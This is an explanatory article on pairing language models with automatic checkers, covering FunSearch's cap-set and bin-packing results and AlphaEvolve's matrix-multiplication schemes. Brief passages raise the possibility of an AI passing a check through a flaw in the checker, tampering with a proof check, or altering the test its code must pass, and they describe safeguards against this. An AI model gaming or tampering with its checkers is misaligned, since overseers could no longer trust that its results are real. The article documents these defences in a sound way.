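# Language models paired with automatic checkers: results that go beyond what humans had recorded

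## Language models, automatic checkers and the limit of human knowledge

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, no three of them in a line. The set was larger than any of its kind that mathematicians had recorded. The paper's system, FunSearch, found it by running a language model and a scoring program in a loop.

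A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code and mathematics, by predicting it one piece at a time. The scoring program is an example of a checker, which is software that scores, accepts or rejects a proposed answer without a person judging each case. Since 2023, several groups have paired language models with checkers and obtained constructions, algorithms and proofs that were missing from the human record, meaning everything people had already written down or published on the question. The results also bear on the claim that language models cannot get beyond what people know because they learn by imitating people.

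### The imitation ceiling

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. If the text reads "the square root of nine is three" and the model gave "three" a probability of 0.8, the penalty for that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. With a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which people continue such a text, whether or not what they write is true. If most writers make the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by making that mistake about as often as they do.

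A model at this stage, before any further training, is a base model. The case for a ceiling on what it can do has three premises:

1. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, and for nothing else.
2. A model that matches what people write can do no better at a task than the best of the people it matches.
3. A discovery is something nobody has yet written, so the training text holds no example of it to match.

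If all three premises hold, a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it, a conclusion called the imitation ceiling.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the second premise in *Transcendence*. They imagine a group of experts who answer questions, with each answer earning some reward. A perfect imitator of the group gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. If three chess players find the best move 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, their imitator finds it 50 per cent of the time. The proof assumes unlimited data, experts who all face the same questions equally often, and a model that draws its answers directly from the probabilities it learned. Zhang and colleagues also show that the result can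 fail without the last assumption.

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of learning by trial and error, give the clearest statement of the third premise. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they write that imitation by itself "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what existing human data can capture. But they expect systems that learn from the results of their own actions to go further.

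Surpassing the people who wrote a language model's training text can mean outperforming each writer individually or all of them together. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model learns from a group, and counts it as surpassing its sources when it outperforms every individual member. A chatbot that knows both cryptography and international law well might pass that test without containing any fact new to the world. Adding to the human record is a harder test, which a new theorem or a larger point set meets.

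### Why an answer can be easier to check than to find

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can try the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, needs only one multiplication to confirm it. Adding two digits to the number can make the search about ten times longer but the multiplication hardly any longer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, relies on this kind of gap between finding an answer and checking it.

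The condition "greater than 1" is necessary because a checker that only multiplied would also accept 1 × 8,051, which is correct but doesn't break 8,051 into smaller numbers. An output that passes because of a flaw in the checker or in the stated problem is a checker exploit. Trying thousands of candidates makes a system more likely to produce one.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to solve. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand sometimes makes every later check easy. The essay lists five properties that suit a task to AI training: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score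 tracks quality closely, and scores distinguish degrees of quality. It predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five.

That is a forecast, and the last property, a graded score, already looks less necessary than the others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wanted a graded score, so they excluded theorem proving, where a proof either passes or fails, from FunSearch's scope. Yet AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from pass-or-fail verdicts on proofs, later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

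### The propose-and-check loop

Systems that exploit the gap share one procedure:

1. People state the problem in a form that the checker can process, such as a scoring function in Python or a theorem in a formal language. They may supply a first attempt, even a trivial one.
2. The model receives the problem, often together with some of the better earlier attempts, and generates many candidates.
3. The checker runs on each candidate, throws out the invalid ones, and scores or accepts the rest.
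4. The best candidates go into later prompts or into the model's training.
5. The cycle repeats until a candidate meets the goal or the budget runs out.

The loop takes two forms, depending on the choice in step 4. In FunSearch the model stays fixed, and the improved programs accumulate in a database. A typical prompt contains two of the better programs. The model writes another, and the system adds it to the database if it runs correctly. This is evolutionary search, in which the system keeps a population of programs, alters the best and retains the alterations that score higher. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples.

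The other form changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs that succeed and adjust the parameters so that similar outputs become more likely. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The gains stay in the parameters and can carry over to problems outside the training set. *rethinking verifiability* treats training as a search too, over ways of answering instead of over answers. Developers can also combine the two forms by training a model on checked outputs and then running a search with it.

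Training of this sort is no longer pure imitation, which matters for safety arguments. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction. That reassurance does not automatically extend to a model that developers then reward for whatever a checker accepts.

Having a program judge the candidates costs less than having people rate them. Silver and Sutton give a second reason to use a program, which is that a system that learns from human ratings cannot discover a strategy whose merit the raters fail to see. The raters' judgment would limit the system, in addition to the limit set by its training text.

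### What repetition can achieve

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a problem has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, because 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. A thousand attempts would give 9.5 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 46,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments, where the chance that every attempt fails on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

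Across a set of problems, the gain from repeated attempts can be far smaller. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competition programming problems. One attempt solved 0.02 per cent of them on average, and 10,000 attempts solved 7.1 per cent. If the model had the same 0.02 per cent chance on every problem, the formula would give 86 per cent. The shortfall means the model had a fair chance on a few problems and almost no chance on most. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because its training data contained less code.

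Repetition raises the chance of success only if a single attempt has some chance of succeeding. The dispute about the ceiling then becomes whether a model trained on human text ever gives a new idea a high enough probability for repetition to help. The formula covers only plain repetition, whereas in a propose-and-check loop later attempts build on earlier ones, so p may rise during the run.

A correct answer among ten thousand attempts is useless, however, if nobody can pick it out. Brown and colleagues also measured this problem, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. A majority vote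 fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyses. An idea that appears once in ten thousand attempts will lose every such vote, so only a checker can identify it.

The checker must also rarely accept wrong answers. If p is still 0.0001 and the checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand, ten thousand attempts will yield, on average, one correct answer and ten wrong ones that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem in programming, where faulty programs that pass their tests limit how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy.

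### Four kinds of checker

Some checkers compute a numerical score, such as the number of points in a valid set, where higher is better. The score may not reflect qualities that the checker's author left out of the formula.

Some candidates are rules for acting, which engineers can judge by running them in a simulator or in a production test on the real system. Romera-Paredes and colleagues scored rules for packing items into bins by how many bins each rule used on simulated batches. Either test can leave out conditions that the rule would meet in later use.

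Some checks are direct computations, such as multiplying two proposed factors or comparing hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and its designers intend that nobody can work backwards from the string to the input. If a proposed input reproduces a published string, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, but it doesn't show who first chose that input or why.

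A **proof assistant** is software that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. Most of the recent results use Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user states a theorem in Lean's language and builds the proof with commands called tactics, each of which may fill in many small steps. Tactics can be as complicated as needed, and a language model can write them, because nobody has to trust them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that they must produce a complete proof for the kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final checking.

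Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics already formalized in Lean, and a new proof can use anything in it. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. The library can also hold statements of unsolved problems. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project for Mathlib that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved.

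A proof assistant can miss a difference between the formal statement and the theorem people had in mind. To express that there are infinitely many primes, a user can write that for every number n some prime is larger than n. If the user types "larger than 0" by mistake, Lean will accept a one-line proof that uses the prime 2 as the example, and the proof will be correct. Extra axioms, which are statements a user adds without proof, are another weak point. According to Lean's manual, an axiom can make false statements provable, and Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

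Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, and the manual lists "unaligned AI" as one of these. A person writes the theorem in a separate file. The tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves the statement in that file. Other programmers have written independent checkers, and several of these accept all of Mathlib in tests by the Lean Kernel Arena. These precautions guard against bugs and tampering, but a person must still judge whether the statement in the file means what mathematicians intend.

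### Grades of novelty

A result can be missing from the human record and still be quite ordinary. The following scale is this reference's own, and it sorts results by what they add:

1. **A fresh problem that experts could already solve.** The solution is absent from the record only because the problem is new, as with a competition question.
2. **A better value for a known quantity.** People had posed the question and recorded their best answer, and the new result improves on it. FunSearch's 512-point set belongs here, since the previous best had 496 points, according to Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a talk by one of the system's developers.
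3. **An open question settled by existing methods.** Nobody had the answer, but the proof combines techniques that specialists already knew.
4. **A new method that others take up.** The result contains an idea that people go on to use on other problems.

The scale does not measure difficulty, since some competition problems are harder than some open questions that nobody had bothered to attempt. A checker also cannot assign the grades. Distinguishing the second grade from a repetition requires knowing the earlier best value, and confirming the third requires a literature search, which may turn up a forgotten solution. The fourth grade depends on what other people do with the result, so a proof may reach it only years after a checker has accepted it.

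## FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch found its 512 points in the grid of all eight-digit strings whose digits are 0, 1 or 2. The n-dimensional version has 3^n points, and its arithmetic wraps around at 3, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Equivalently, they add up to zero in every coordinate. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line.

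In dimension 2 there are nine points and twelve lines, and the largest cap sets have four points. One example is 00, 01, 10 and 11. These points use only two of the three values, so any three of them on a line would have to agree in both coordinates, which distinct points cannot do. Adding any fifth point to this set would complete a line. For example, 22 completes the line 00, 11, 22.

By the same argument, the 2^n strings of 0s and 1s form a cap set in every dimension n, but from dimension 3 onwards there are larger ones. The maximum sizes in dimensions 3 to 6 are 9, 20, 45 and 112. For dimensions above 6, mathematicians have only bounds on the maximum.

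A computer can test a proposed cap set quickly. Two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can go through every pair and check whether the third point is also in the set. A set of 512 points has only 130,816 pairs.

Finding a large cap set is much harder. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and, according to Fawzi, about seven million lines. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that exhaustive search could in principle find the largest cap set, since there are only finitely many sets to test. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3^1600, a number with more than 750 digits. Any practical search has to skip nearly all of these sets, possibly including the best ones. The previous record in dimension 8 came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets.

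### A search over priority functions

FunSearch searches for a rule that generates a cap set. People wrote a fixed program, called the skeleton, which adds points one at a time in order of priority. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities. In outline, the skeleton and the evaluator work like this:

```
solve(n, priority):
    points = all 3^n points, highest priority first
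    cap = empty set
    for p in points:
        if p completes no line with two points of cap:
            add p to cap
    return cap

score = size of solve(8, priority)
```

The loop skips every point that would complete a line, whatever priorities the function assigns. Even a bad function therefore produces a valid cap set, though a small one, so there are few ways to exploit the checker.

The team started from a function that gives every point priority 0. The skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order, so it selects exactly the strings of 0s and 1s. A point containing a 2 is excluded because it completes a line with two earlier points, one made by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. In dimension 8, the search therefore began at 256 points.

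In dimension 3, the constant function gives eight points, but a better function gives nine, the maximum. It assigns a point (a, b, c) priority 1 if c = a² + b², with the arithmetic wrapping around at 3, and priority 0 otherwise. The nine points with priority 1 form a cap set, so the greedy loop takes all of them. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, uses this cap set as a starting point for much larger constructions.

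To improve the function, FunSearch repeats these steps:

1. A database holds ten separate populations of priority functions, called islands. The system picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It writes both into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the bare header of a function named `priority_v2`.
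3. The model writes the missing body, four times for each prompt. Most of the experiments used Codey, a Google model trained further on code.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with each new function. It discards functions that fail to run or that exceed the limits on time and memory, which were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets.
5. The surviving functions join the island that supplied the prompt, together with their scores.

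A population can get stuck around a fairly good function that every small change makes worse. So every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

### The 512-point set

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found a 512-point cap set in dimension 8, which beat the old record of 496. At that rate, it would take about 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success. Checking the set proves that the maximum size is at least 512, but it doesn't show whether a larger set exists.

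Because the output was a program, the team could study how it produced the set. The greedy loop first chose 128 points with no zeros, then 256 with four nonzero digits and 128 with five. A cap set has no inherent order, so a plain list of its points might have hidden this pattern. The set contained half of the 256 strings without zeros, and the team wanted to know which half.

The code gave a hint by comparing the second digit with the eighth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the sixth. The 128 points are exactly those in which at least two of these three pairs match. Using similar rules for the remaining points, the team wrote out a construction that needs no search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it was previously unclear whether the best cap sets have short descriptions.

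### A symmetry and a better growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with the dimension than about its value in any one dimension. The largest cap set in dimension n has roughly c^n points for large n, and the goal is to find c. Joining every string of one cap set to every string of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of their dimensions and whose size is the product of their sizes. Repeatedly combining a cap set of size s in dimension n with itself in this way shows that c is at least s^(1/n).

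The 512-point set in dimension 8 gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, on the growth rate of cap sets. The 112-point set in dimension 6 already gave a bound of about 2.195, so the record in dimension 8 did not by itself improve the best known bound.

Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining several small cap sets into a large one. The admissible sets that FunSearch searched for consist of strings of n digits, each with exactly w nonzero digits, and no two strings have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two zeros and one nonzero digit. The set has full size if it contains a string for every choice of w positions.

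*New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised the lower bound on c to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. Tyrrell used a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that searches for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of constraints, to find admissible sets. FunSearch then found a full-size admissible set of 792 strings with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

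The larger gain came after people read the code and saw that the priority function treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. To make the pattern clearer, the team ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score that favoured functions whose high-priority strings ended up in the set. They confirmed that rotating the three digits within any group leaves the set unchanged. Fewer than 1 per cent of full-size sets with these parameters have this symmetry, but all three runs that found a full-size set produced a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to a preference for short programs, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe.

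The team guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and wrote a new skeleton that searches only for those. Up to rotation, only seven patterns of three digits are allowed. With 24 coordinates, the search covers about 5.8 million combinations of patterns (7^8) instead of 282 billion strings (3^24). The search found a full-size set with n = 15 and w = 10, and then a partial set of 237,984 strings with n = 24 and w = 17. The partial set raised the lower bound on c to 2.2202. The best upper bound, which Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2017, is about 2.755, so most of the gap between the bounds remained.

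### Which parts of the system mattered

The supplement tests FunSearch's components on the symmetric problem with n = 15 and w = 10, where a full-size set has 3,003 strings. The complete system found one in two of five runs. The team then removed one component at a time, again with five runs each:

| Version | Runs that found a full-size set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
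| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the prompt never changes) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one, or even none, could be due to chance. The average scores are more informative, and they fell most when the team removed the program skeleton or the evolutionary search.

The team also replaced the language model with random edits to the code, such as inserting an operation or changing one of its arguments. They tuned these edits to make FunSearch's best programs reachable. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run fell at least 240 strings short of a full-size set. StarCoder, a smaller open model, also failed to find a full-size set in five runs, but it found sets that beat Tyrrell's bound.

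The search went much faster with a language model than with random editing, according to figures the team gave the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis (2024) reports in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the best run started 1,161 strings short of full size and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. Random editing needed more than a million programs to get within 800 strings of full size. This evidence suggests that the model was good at proposing code changes worth trying.

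Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a leading SAT solver on admissible sets of increasing size. For each size, they ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra help, the solver completed only the smallest case, with n = 9 and w = 5, while FunSearch completed every case up to n = 12 and w = 7. With constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, the solver reached n = 11. FunSearch reached n = 15 by using the symmetry, which the solver did not have as a constraint, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

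Reproducing one of these experiments with StarCoder would take about two million samples and two days. The team estimated the cost at $800 to $1,400.

### Packing bins

FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, a practical task in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time. A program must put each item into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. Two common rules are first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which takes the fullest bin with enough room. The team started from best fit and used FunSearch to rewrite the function that ranks the bins.

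On simulated batches of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03 per cent. The item sizes came from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling loads. The gains were smaller on a standard collection of test problems, where the excess fell from 5.81 to 5.30 per cent on the smallest problems and from 4.94 to 2.47 per cent on the largest.

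The rule for the standard collection gives a bin the top score if the item would leave at most 2 units of space. The score falls to its lowest when 8 or 9 units would remain, then rises slightly for roomier bins. The rule thus accepts a very tight fit and otherwise avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

The evidence of improvement is weaker for bin packing than for cap sets. A valid 512-point set proves that a cap set of that size exists, whereas the bin-packing scores are averages over particular test data. First fit and best fit are also modest baselines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier automatically evolved rules that beat best fit by keeping a memory of past items.

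### Davis's objections

In a review a few weeks after publication, Davis called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. Google DeepMind, which built the system, had presented it as the start of something that could help with pressing problems in science and engineering. Davis saw essentially no reason to believe that, and doubted that the mathematical results were more significant than those of earlier AI systems.

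Much of Davis's review is about what people contributed. They chose the problem, wrote the greedy algorithm and the evaluator, and decided which function to evolve. Davis gives Ellenberg, a leading expert on cap sets and a co-author of the FunSearch paper, "99.99%" of the credit for exploiting the symmetry, though the supplement describes that step as the team's work. Davis still considers this back-and-forth between the program and the people reading its code the most interesting part of the project. It depended on FunSearch producing readable code.

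Davis also argued that the model showed no mathematical understanding, because nobody told it what problem it was working on, and that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability in the same role. This slightly overstates the case, because the published problem specification opens with "Finds large cap sets" and the description inside the priority function also mentions the cap set. The prompt follows the layout of that specification, so the model most likely received both phrases. But it did not receive the greedy algorithm or the evaluator, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree that it probably made little use of context. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

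Davis questioned how widely FunSearch applies. The paper had said that the system works best with a fast evaluator, a graded score and a skeleton with one replaceable part, and Davis suspected that it works only under these conditions. The problems also need many intermediate solutions of varying quality, so that a search can improve step by step. The paper's other mathematical successes fit this description. For example, in a problem about sending messages without error over a noisy channel, FunSearch found a set of 754 elements, when the previous best was 748. Davis asked which other problems the team had tried without success, since the paper did not list any.

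In *X-evolve* (2025), Zhai, Wei and colleagues told the model what the problem was and suggested that it compare digits in mirrored and neighbouring positions. The model marked parts of its programs as adjustable, and an ordinary search then tried the combinations. This system matched the best-known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 8, and they report needing up to a hundred times fewer model calls than earlier methods. They found that the hint helped a great deal, but it came from people and resembles what the FunSearch team had learned from the winning code. They also found that a more capable model made little difference as long as it followed instructions, which supports Davis's view that the search hardly draws on the model's mathematical knowledge.

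Davis's forecast has held up less well than the analysis. Davis called FunSearch "one of the most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics. By June 2026, Fawzi was describing the approach as very widely used, and its successor AlphaEvolve had contributed to hundreds of mathematical problems. Later experiments tested the separate question of whether such systems beat much simpler searches.

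### What has happened to the records

The record in dimension 8 was still 512 points in November 2026, according to *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). The paper raises the record in dimension 9 from 1,082 to 1,104 points, and in dimension 11 from 5,504 to 5,744. Holden used OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra to explore constructions, write code and prepare the paper. The paper proves both results with short arguments that do not depend on a computer check.

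Holden also explains where the 512 points come from. Switching the sign of the last two coordinates, which swaps 1 and 2, leaves Hill's 112-point set in dimension 6 unchanged. Sixteen of its points have zeros in both coordinates, and the switch exchanges the other 96 in 48 pairs. Holden replaces the two coordinates with four and makes eight copies of each of the 16 points and of one point from each pair. This gives 8 × (16 + 48) = 512 points, and the resulting set is FunSearch's up to a change of coordinates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed the resemblance to Hill's set. No one had recorded the record-breaking set before FunSearch found it, even though it is so closely related to a classical one.

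The bound on the growth rate has moved further:

| Year | Lower bound on c | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn | Combining smaller cap sets |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel | Admissible sets |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell | SAT solver and an extended construction |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | FunSearch with the symmetry |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues | Language-model search with the symmetry |
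| September 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund, as cited by Lu | Announced construction |
| November 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu | Recursive construction |

FunSearch's gain of 0.0022 was the largest in twenty years, but Lu's is more than three times as large. Lu used a construction that nests copies of itself, adding 1,000 dimensions at each level, rather than looking for a bigger admissible set. Exact integer calculations confirm the bound. One of the construction's building blocks comes from FunSearch's 512-point set. Deleting a coordinate from those points makes 160 pairs coincide, and Lu builds on the resulting 160 positions.

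Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that some larger construction always does better than multiplying one good cap set by itself, although their method would have improved the record at the time only in the 452nd decimal place.

On this reference's novelty scale, the bound of 2.2202 and the 512-point set both belong in the second grade. The symmetry arguably belongs in the fourth, because Zhai and colleagues used it in their own search. The model wrote the code that contained the pattern, but people recognised the symmetry and stated it as a general idea.

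## AlphaEvolve: matrix multiplication, open problems and Google's data centres

FunSearch could change one short Python function inside a program that people had written. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite the whole program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google DeepMind system's first results. The system found a way to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications than earlier methods, improved the best known answers to about a fifth of the more than 50 mathematical problems it was given, and sped up software that Google runs every day.

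### From one function to whole programs

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop. According to Novikov and colleagues, the two systems differ in these ways:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
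| Model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Also instructions, test results and background reading |
| Scores | One | Several |

Users mark the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. In the paper's example, the evaluation function lies outside the marked parts, so the models can't alter the test their code must pass. Users can also add equations, advice or research papers to the prompt.

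The language model usually outputs a list of edits, called a diff, rather than a whole function. Each edit quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the lines that replace them. The system applies the edits and runs the new program on small test cases, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones.

AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones.

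AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs that score well on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt leads to more varied proposals. A language model can also grade, in a separate call, qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. Because that grade comes from a model's judgment, it gives less assurance than a computed score.

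For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the answer. Each program received the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large gains from random starting points, and later ones specialised in small refinements.

A single evolved search program can try a great many candidates by itself, so the number of samples no longer measures the total work. This may explain part of the drop from millions of samples to thousands, which Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls remarkable and unexpected. People had found a symmetry by reading FunSearch's code, which described how to build an object, but code that describes how to search for one may reveal little about why the object is good. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build the answer directly still work better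 when the answer is highly symmetric.

To see which components mattered, the team removed them one at a time on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, with three runs per target. Results got worse when every prompt contained the same initial program, when the prompt left out background information, when the system could change only one function, when a single small model replaced the pair of models, and when the models could no longer suggest improvements to their own prompts. The team tested only the first two changes on sphere packing. FunSearch, unlike AlphaEvolve, gained nothing from larger models. These tests did not compare AlphaEvolve with a much simpler search, but later experiments did.

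### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B to get each entry of the result C. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method takes eight in total.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

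```
m1 = a11 (b12 − b22)            m5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a11 + a12) b22            m6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
m3 = (a21 + a22) b11            m7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
m4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m5 + m4 − m2 + m6         c12 = m1 + m2
c21 = m3 + m6                   c22 = m5 + m7 + m1 − m3
```

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. Then c₁₁ = 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19, which agrees with the usual calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

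In every product, the part from A is to the left of the part from B, so the formulas still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Two 4×4 matrices can therefore be multiplied by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks, using Strassen's formulas on the blocks, and using them again for each of the seven block products. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

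The same idea extends to larger matrices. If a scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications, then applying it repeatedly to n×n matrices, where n is a power of 4, takes n^(log₄ r) multiplications. One multiplication fewer at the bottom makes a growing difference:

| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024×1,024 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 3 | 1,074 million |
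| Strassen's, used twice | 49 | 2.807 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | 2.792 | 255 million |

AlphaEvolve's exponent was not a record. Davis points out that the best exponent known in theory was already about 2.37 in June 2025 (a later section covers the new bound of October 2026). The methods behind that figure are completely impractical, but schemes for small matrices can run on real computers.

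### How AlphaEvolve reached 48

Each product in a 4×4 scheme multiplies a combination of A's 16 entries by a combination of B's 16 entries, and contributes to the 16 entries of C. That makes 48 coefficients per product, or 2,304 for 48 products. These coefficients must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each choice of an entry from A, an entry from B and an entry from C. For example, the term a₁₁b₁₁ must appear in c₁₁ with a total coefficient of 1 and must cancel out of c₁₂.

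Solving these equations is hard, but checking a solution takes only arithmetic. The team gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. Over 15 successful changes to that program, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape poor solutions, a penalty that pulled coefficients towards whole numbers and halves, and a limit on large values that tightened and loosened in cycles. The evaluator scored each program by the smallest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number.

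A gradual search produces coefficients such as 0.4999998, which may satisfy the equations only approximately. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half before testing the scheme, so any scheme that passed was exactly correct.

AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. It also beat the best known schemes for 13 other matrix sizes. Multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix took 63 multiplications instead of 66, and a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix took 90 instead of 93. For 5×5 matrices it only matched the known 93, and for 3×3 matrices the known 23, though nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

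### Other schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications

People had published 4×4 schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications long before AlphaEvolve. They relied on the fact that ordinary numbers commute, meaning that xy = yx. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so it needs two products of the first kind, or 32 for all 16 entries. The correction a₁a₂ depends only on the row of A, so it can be calculated once and reused across the row. The row corrections take 8 multiplications and the column corrections another 8. The total is 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's.

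But multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives b₂a₂, and the identity needs a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices. Winograd's trick therefore fails on blocks, which rules out applying it repeatedly to multiply large matrices. Novikov and colleagues exclude such schemes from the comparison for this reason.

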